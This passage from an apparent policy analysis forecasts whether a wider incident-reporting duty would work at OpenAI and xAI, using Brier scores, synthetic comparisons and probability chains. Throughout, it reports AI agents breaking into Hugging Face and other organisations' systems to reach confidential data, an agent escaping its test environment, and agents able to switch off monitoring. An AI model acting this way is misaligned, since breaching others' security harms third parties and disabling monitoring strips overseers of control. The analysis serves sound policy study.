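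The department found the breach in the company's fraud programme and did not treat the loose panel as one. But without the accident, prosecutors might have let the agreement expire without finding a breach. A forecast that "the government will find no breach" could then have come true even though the programme was just as poor.

Unlike the other two orders, Wells Fargo's let outsiders see whether the bank was obeying, and it made the bank lose money for delay as well as disobedience, because the bank could not grow until it repaired its controls. A judge could copy this design by limiting the computing power OpenAI uses for training until an outside reviewer approves the company's controls. The Wells Fargo case suggests that OpenAI would probably stay within the limit, but that its estimate of when the controls would be ready would be unreliable.

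### How to check a forecast about one company

A forecaster can check whether an outcome happened by reading the resolution criteria, but needs an estimate of the baseline to check whether the measure caused it. Forecasters can estimate the baseline in several ways after the event.

One method is to build a synthetic comparison, a weighted mix of other firms used to estimate how the company would have done without the measure. Wells Fargo's asset cap is a simple example, using figures from the banks' annual reports.

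| Bank | Assets at end of 2017 | Assets at end of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $2.53 trillion | $4.00 trillion | +58% |
| Bank of America | $2.28 trillion | $3.26 trillion | +43% |
| Citigroup | $1.84 trillion | $2.35 trillion | +28% |
| Wells Fargo | $1.95 trillion | $1.93 trillion | −1% |

The other three grew by 43% on average. At that rate Wells Fargo would have reached about $2.79 trillion, so the cap seems to have held it back by about $860 billion. The 43% average counts each bank equally, whereas a proper synthetic comparison would weight them to track Wells Fargo closely before 2018. The estimate is probably too high, because some customers Wells Fargo turned away must have gone to the other three.

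To judge whether a gap like this could be chance, researchers calculate the same gap for each of the other firms, as if that firm had been the target. If the real target has the largest gap of four firms, the probability of that happening by chance is one in four. With five AI developers it is one in five, however large the gap. Reaching the usual 5% limit takes at least 20 firms.

AI developers also make poor comparisons for one another because the same laws bind most of them. Once SB 53 took effect, it covered every large American developer, so none could serve as a comparison. Developers also react to each other, as when Anthropic searched its old logs after OpenAI's disclosure. If a measure at OpenAI leads its rivals to improve too, comparing them will make the measure look less effective than it was. Comparing developers works better for a court order, which would bind only OpenAI, but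 its rivals might still change their practices to avoid a lawsuit.

Another approach uses staggered start dates, as the study of data breach laws did. Remer and Orchinik (2024) use a version of this before-and-after comparison, along with synthetic comparisons and a method that matches similar routes, to study four US airline mergers. An airline flies thousands of routes, and a merger removes a competitor on only some of them. AI developers don't provide this kind of variation, because they run the same models in every state and the three state laws have only two main start dates.

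Start dates can mislead even when there are many of them. Ashenfelter and colleagues cite evidence that merging banks and airlines raised prices before their mergers were complete. AI developers may likewise prepare for a law before its start date, so a comparison that begins on that date can miss part of the law's effect.

For a single company, documents written before the outcome may be the best evidence. Suppose D's calendar from January sets a release for 1 March, an evaluator reports a flaw on 20 February, and the minutes of the next meeting record a delay until staff have fixed it. This supports the claimed mechanism much better than a fall in the number of flaws would. Forecasters should also record their forecast beforehand, including exactly what will count as the outcome. For example, after Marathon and Ashland merged their petroleum businesses, two teams of researchers found that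 a wholesale price of petrol had risen, but one of them also looked at prices at the pump and found no increase. Someone who could choose between the two measures afterwards could support either verdict on the merger.

But D controls its own documents, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes common legal advice to companies to avoid writing down dangers, since the documents may help an opponent in court. Overlapping laws also weaken this check. If D's minutes list SB 53, New York's law and the European Code as reasons for a delay, nobody can tell whether any one of them would have been enough to cause it.

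### What a Brier score leaves out

Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave D an 80% chance of success scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if D succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

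The score measures only how accurate a forecast was under the conditions that occurred. Suppose two forecasters both give D a 90% chance of reporting its incidents on time under a new law. One puts the chance without the law at 80% and the other at 20%, so they estimate the law's effect at 10 and 70 percentage points. If the law passes and D reports on time, both score 0.01, even though they disagree about whether the law was worth passing.

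A partial remedy is to score the baseline forecasts for bills that fail, since we can then observe what happens without the measure. Over many bills, this would show which forecasters tend to set baselines too low. It still wouldn't score a forecast of an individual measure's effect, and bills that fail may differ from bills that pass.

The small number of developers also makes it hard to tell which forecasters are better. Suppose some event truly has a 70% chance each time, one forecaster always says 70%, and another always says 50%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.25. Luck can easily hide a difference of 0.04, which reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent forecasts. Five developers with three new measures each a year would supply 15 forecasts a year, so the comparison would take almost six years. It would take longer if the forecasts tended to succeed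 or fail together, as forecasts about rival companies under overlapping laws probably would.

### When a forecast is likely to be reliable

These records suggest six conditions under which a forecast about one company is more likely to be right. A forecast can meet them even if it predicts that the measure will fail, as when a forecaster is rightly confident that a vague pledge will change nothing.

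| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is near in time | Mostly argued | Wells Fargo's managers misjudged a slow repair by about six years, but that is one case |
| The chain of steps is short | Supported in other fields | Sales of whole businesses succeeded more often than sales of selected assets, and regulators predicted unit costs better than totals |
| The measure clearly covers the event | Supported | Hospital staff thought most unreported harm was not reportable, and SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in |
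| Outsiders can see the conduct | Supported in other fields | Repeat readings, with other reforms, made Gujarat's auditors more honest |
| The company is stable | Argued, with mixed evidence | Airlines' conduct departed from the model after mergers, but simulations also failed in the calm markets for syrup and motor oil |
| Enforcement is credible | Supported for conduct, argued for forecasts | In Gujarat, the plants that cut pollution were those with most to fear from the regulator |

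Even where the status is "supported", the evidence mostly shows that a condition changes how firms behave or how well an order works. The claim that these conditions lead to more accurate forecasts is an inference. No study has scored forecasts about AI developers and checked whether these conditions distinguish accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones.

Forecasting is easier when enforcement is credible, because the outcome then depends less on motives that outsiders can't observe. It is also easier when enforcement is plainly absent, because the forecaster can expect the company to do roughly what it would have done anyway. It is harder when a regulator has large powers and nobody knows whether it will use them, as is now the case with the European AI Office.

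A forecast that OpenAI will register in New York by the legal deadline meets nearly all the conditions, because the deadline is close, registering is a single act, and the law plainly covers the company. Almost none of the conditions hold for a forecast that the Illinois audits will reduce the number of dangerous models OpenAI releases by 2030.

### How much evidence to demand before acting

If most forecasts about AI measures are unreliable, legislators could wait for better evidence or act without it. Several people have argued for a high standard of proof. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote in his 2024 veto of SB 1047 that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer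 systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of the risk from human-level AI because no past data exists to calibrate them.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), 17 researchers present the most careful version of this position. They call for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal", and they also want governments to invest in research on risks. Caution is reasonable, since a restriction based on a wrong guess can do harm and be hard to reverse.

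Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers find some harms much easier to measure than others, and unprecedented disasters leave no data until they happen. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more proof to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, and process rules, which govern the procedures developers follow. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

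The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Rishi Bommasani, the first of the 17 authors, was also a lead writer of the California report of 2025. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues count historical cases, modelling and simulations as evidence, because the science of AI is too immature to rely on randomised trials, and they recommend policies that generate more evidence. Both sides could support a reporting duty, but they are more likely to disagree about a rule that lets a regulator stop a release.

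The claim that process rules produce evidence is also a policy hypothesis, and its record so far is mixed. SB 53 is mostly a process rule, yet eleven months after it took effect the public still didn't know how many incident reports California had received. Casper and colleagues anticipate part of this problem by proposing that the public see redacted documents and that courts compare developers' records, so that the paperwork is not a formality. They also consider the burden of process rules light, because the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. If so, some of the rules would change little at those developers.

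The standard of proof can depend on the consequences of a mistake. A measure is worth adopting if the chance that it works, multiplied by the benefit if it does, exceeds its cost. A hypothetical reporting rule that costs the developer $2 million and would be worth $20 million if it worked needs more than a 10% chance of working. A hypothetical compulsory six-month halt that costs $2 billion and would be worth $4 billion needs more than a 50% chance. A forecaster who gives both measures a 40% chance, plus or minus 20 percentage points, has enough evidence to recommend the reporting rule but not enough to settle the argument about the halt.

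## A worked forecast: a wider incident-reporting duty at OpenAI

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would watch for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Hugging Face break-in fits this wording but fell outside SB 53's current definition of a critical safety incident.

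The proposal includes monitoring but no reports to the state. The forecast below therefore assumes that a developer must also report such an event to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it.

California has not enacted the proposal. OpenAI published it ten days before the legislative session ended, and the AI safety laws the governor signed in September deal with auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The governor's November recommendations would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline to 48 hours. CalMatters reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. But an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, and only an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote, could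 bind OpenAI sooner.

The forecast therefore assumes that a coin toss decides whether the duty takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the duty does not take effect, only the laws already passed will apply that year, including New York's, which also starts on 1 January.

### The two hypotheses

Both hypotheses concern incidents in which an AI agent that OpenAI is running for its own purposes gets past another organisation's security controls and obtains confidential information. Such agents include those that OpenAI's staff use in their daily work, which the company could argue are in neither training nor evaluation.

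- **Reporting:** OpenAI discovers the first such event of 2027 within 30 days of its start, and tells Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it.
- **Frequency:** At most two such events start in 2027.

The 30-day limit is there because the legal deadline runs only from discovery, so a company that noticed a break-in a year late could still report it on time. A report that late would not achieve the law's aim. According to SB 53's findings, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to emerging threats.

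California's complaint against OpenAI names four outside victims, twice the threshold of two. They are Hugging Face, the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Some of the four may not have lost confidential information, and the complaint may not name every victim.

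### OpenAI's delays in 2026

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced the incident the next day. A Reuters article, cited in a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states, reported that the company took a week to notice the intrusion. By then the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

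The Australian case is less certain. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The forecast assumes that the websites included a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, that OpenAI discovered the access in August, and that it told the Australian government on 10 September. IBTimes UK's account doesn't confirm those three details, so they deserve less weight than the Hugging Face dates.

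| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 9 to 13 July | June |
| Discovery by OpenAI | 20 July | August (assumed) |
| Disclosure by OpenAI | 21 July, to the public | 10 September, to the Australian government (assumed) |
| From first access to discovery | 11 days | 32 to 91 days |
| From discovery to disclosure | 1 day | 10 to 40 days |

OpenAI would have met both time limits for Hugging Face if it had also told Cal OES on 21 July. For the Medicare portal, it would have missed the 30-day limit, and would have met the 15-day limit only if it discovered the access on or after 26 August. In both cases the delay before discovery was probably longer than the delay after it, which suggests that noticing an event is at least as big a problem as reporting it.

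OpenAI noticed a later escape much faster. On 20 September an agent got out of its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

### A probability for each link

All the probabilities below are illustrative judgements. Someone who read the same evidence could reasonably choose others.

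**Detection.** KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted in July that it had not watched its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. The September escape suggests that its monitoring has improved since then. OpenAI says it has expanded monitoring during training and evaluations that give models access to tools, but in October it reported that agents used inside the company could switch monitoring off. Without the duty, a 70% chance of discovery within 30 days seems reasonable. The duty raises this only to 80%, because OpenAI says it already does much of what it is proposing to make compulsory.

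**Coverage.** The Hugging Face agents reached five customer datasets and could read stored credentials, so OpenAI would find it hard to deny that the duty covers a repeat. It could more easily dispute coverage if the agent was in daily use, or if the data was badly protected but not clearly confidential. The forecast gives an 80% chance that the duty covers the event and OpenAI accepts that it does.

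**Timely report.** If OpenAI accepts that the duty applies, it has an 85% chance of meeting the deadline. The first report can be short, and OpenAI has good reason to be careful about deadlines because the state is already suing it. The main risk is a dispute about when OpenAI discovered the incident, since staff may see a suspicious log weeks before anyone confirms what it means.

OpenAI might also report an event to the state voluntarily. According to the complaint, it had made public 27 of more than 80 losses of control, or about a third. The chance of a voluntary report may be higher than that because most of the 80 were probably less serious than a break-in at another organisation, or lower because telling Cal OES within 15 days is harder than telling the public eventually. The forecast uses a 40% chance, which allows for the possibility that OpenAI will have to report the event to New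 York or the European Union anyway and so have little reason to withhold it from California.

The chance that a timely report includes the important facts is 60% with the duty and 50% without it. OpenAI published detailed reports about the Hugging Face incident, but California accuses it of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Leaving out important facts is harder when an incident is famous than when only OpenAI knows about it.

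**Action by the state.** The state counts as acting if, within 30 days, a state body opens an inquiry, warns possible victims or alerts another authority. The attorney general's lawsuit shows that California will act on a serious event. But according to Ziosi, California has to decide how to triage incident information as it implements the law, and a busy office could leave a report unread. The forecast gives a 55% chance of action with the duty and 45% without it, because officials may feel less obliged to follow up a voluntary notice.

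| Link | Without the duty | With the duty | Plausible range with the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the event within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60–0.90 |
| The duty covers the event and OpenAI accepts this | – | 0.80 | 0.50–0.95 |
| OpenAI tells Cal OES on time, if covered | – | 0.85 | 0.70–0.95 |
| OpenAI tells Cal OES on time, if not covered | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20–0.60 |
| The report is complete | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35–0.80 |
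| The state acts on it | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30–0.75 |

### The reporting hypothesis

Without the duty, the chance of a timely report is 0.70 × 0.40, or 28%. With it, OpenAI can report because it must or because it chooses to, so the chance is:

0.80 × (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.40) ≈ 0.61

The duty therefore adds about 33 percentage points. If the errors in the separate links are independent, the plausible range for the 61% is about 40% to 73%.

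Multiplying by the last two links gives the chance that the state also receives a complete report and acts on it, which is about 20% with the duty (0.61 × 0.60 × 0.55) and 6% without it. The duty would more than triple the chance of achieving the law's aim, but would still usually fail.

The next table moves one link at a time from the bottom to the top of its range and leaves the others alone.

| Link | Chance of a timely report | Chance that the state acts on a complete one |
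|---|---|---|
| Detection | 46% to 68% | 15% to 23% |
| Coverage | 50% to 66% | 17% to 22% |
| Timely report, if covered | 51% to 67% | 17% to 22% |
| Complete report | No change | 12% to 27% |
| Action by the state | No change | 11% to 27% |

Detection most affects whether a timely report arrives. If the forecast also covers what the state does with the report, the last two links, completeness and state action, matter more, and state action matters slightly more than completeness. A bill that only shortened the deadline would do little to change detection, completeness or state action.

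The duty's effect depends heavily on how likely OpenAI is to report voluntarily. If OpenAI had only a 20% chance of telling Cal OES without being required to, the duty would add 44 percentage points. If the chance were 60%, it would add 22. The chance of voluntary reporting is hard to estimate because the best evidence for it, the 27 disclosures out of 80 or more, comes from one side of a lawsuit.

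### The frequency hypothesis

Ziosi expects such incidents to become more frequent as models become more capable, but OpenAI has tightened its test environments since the summer, which should make them less frequent. Suppose the expected number of events at OpenAI in 2027 is three without the duty.

A reporting duty might make the company more careful, and better monitoring might stop an agent before it reaches anything confidential. But data breach laws cut identity theft by only about 6%, and OpenAI's September run continued for two hours after the company detected the escape. A reasonable guess is a 10% cut, with a range from zero to 30%. A 10% cut would lower the average to 2.7.

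If the events are independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of at most two, where λ is the average number:

P(at most two) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ² ÷ 2)

The hypothesis has a 42% chance of success without the duty and a 49% chance with it. Even if the duty cut the expected number of events by 30%, the chance would rise only to 65%. The chance depends much more on how many events OpenAI would have on average without the duty. That baseline chance would be 92% if the average were one event and 6% if it were six. The formula also makes the forecast overconfident, because one badly isolated test environment can cause several events in a row.

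Counting only the events that OpenAI discovers would give the wrong answer. Without the duty it would discover 70% of three events, or 2.1 on average. With the duty it would discover 80% of 2.7, or 2.16. The recorded number would rise slightly even though the true number had fallen by a tenth.

### The same duty at xAI

xAI has left a much thinner record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, but neither KPBS nor Constantin mentions such a disclosure by xAI. It may have had no break-ins, missed them or kept quiet about them. xAI also published no explanation when it revised its safety framework in June 2026. In its favour, it signed the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice, so it should already have a procedure for reporting incidents to a regulator.

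| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery within 30 days, without and with the duty | 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.40 and 0.65 |
| Coverage | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Timely report, if covered | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Timely report, if not covered | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a timely report without the duty | 28% | 4% |
| Chance of a timely report with the duty | 61% | 35% |
| Effect of the duty | 33 points | 31 points |

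The duty is much less likely to succeed at xAI (35%) than at OpenAI (61%), but it makes almost as much difference at xAI, because xAI would probably report so little without it. It also improves detection more at xAI, assuming that xAI currently monitors its models less than OpenAI does. A legislator who compared only the chances of success would conclude that the duty was better suited to OpenAI.

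The xAI figures are also less certain. A company's silence is weak evidence of what it would do under a clear legal duty. If the chance of a timely report for a covered event is anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85, the overall chance ranges from about 20% to 46% with every other link fixed. The evidence about xAI's past events is too limited to forecast how often such events will happen.

Large companies may also be able to afford the duty more easily than small ones. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that one chief executive thinks OpenAI can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than its competitors. This advantage could be greater over small developers than over xAI, which belongs to SpaceX.

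### What would change the numbers

The next event will change the detection estimate the most. Suppose the forecaster gives the present estimate of 0.80 the weight of four past cases. If OpenAI's own monitors catch the next event, the estimate rises to (3.2 + 1) ÷ 5, or 0.84, and the chance of a timely report under the duty rises to 64%. If OpenAI takes more than 30 days to discover the event, the estimate falls to 3.2 ÷ 5, or 0.64, and the chance of a timely report falls to 49%.

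The lawsuit could change the baseline. California wants a court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If such an order raised the probability of detection without the duty to 0.80, the duty would add 29 points instead of 33. Evidence from the case might also show when OpenAI discovered the Australian access, and how many of the 80 losses of control involved another organisation's confidential data.

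A 48-hour deadline would make timely reports less likely but more useful. OpenAI would still have met it for Hugging Face, but not for the Medicare portal on any possible date in August. If the shorter deadline cut the chance of a timely report to 65% for a covered event and 25% for any other, the overall chance with the duty would be 46%, compared with 18% without it.

### Scoring the forecast

The duty will probably not be in force in 2027. If it isn't, the forecasts that assume no duty will be scored, which are 28% for a timely report and 42% for at most two events. The forecasts that assume the duty would be void, as would the estimates of its effect.

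Both hypotheses should stay open until 30 June 2028, because break-ins can take months to come to light. Even then, the evidence may be incomplete, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Cal OES summary due in January 2028 will be anonymised. The forecaster could ask Cal OES to confirm only whether a report arrived on time. If Cal OES refuses and no other evidence appears, the forecaster should publish two scores, one for each possible answer.

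If no event occurs, the reporting hypothesis is void, because there was nothing to report, and the frequency hypothesis succeeds. The forecaster still gets a score for having expected an event. An average of three events a year implies a 95% chance of at least one, so a year without any would give a Brier score of 0.90, which is very poor.

But events may have happened in a year when none became known. If 70% of events come to light, there is a 12% chance that none comes to light and a 5% chance that none happens at all. After a quiet year, the chance that nothing happened would be only about 41%, so the frequency forecast should then be marked as provisional. Cal OES could get better evidence by having an outside evaluator stage a harmless break-in at a decoy organisation without warning the staff who monitor OpenAI's agents. Cal OES would then time how long the report takes to arrive.
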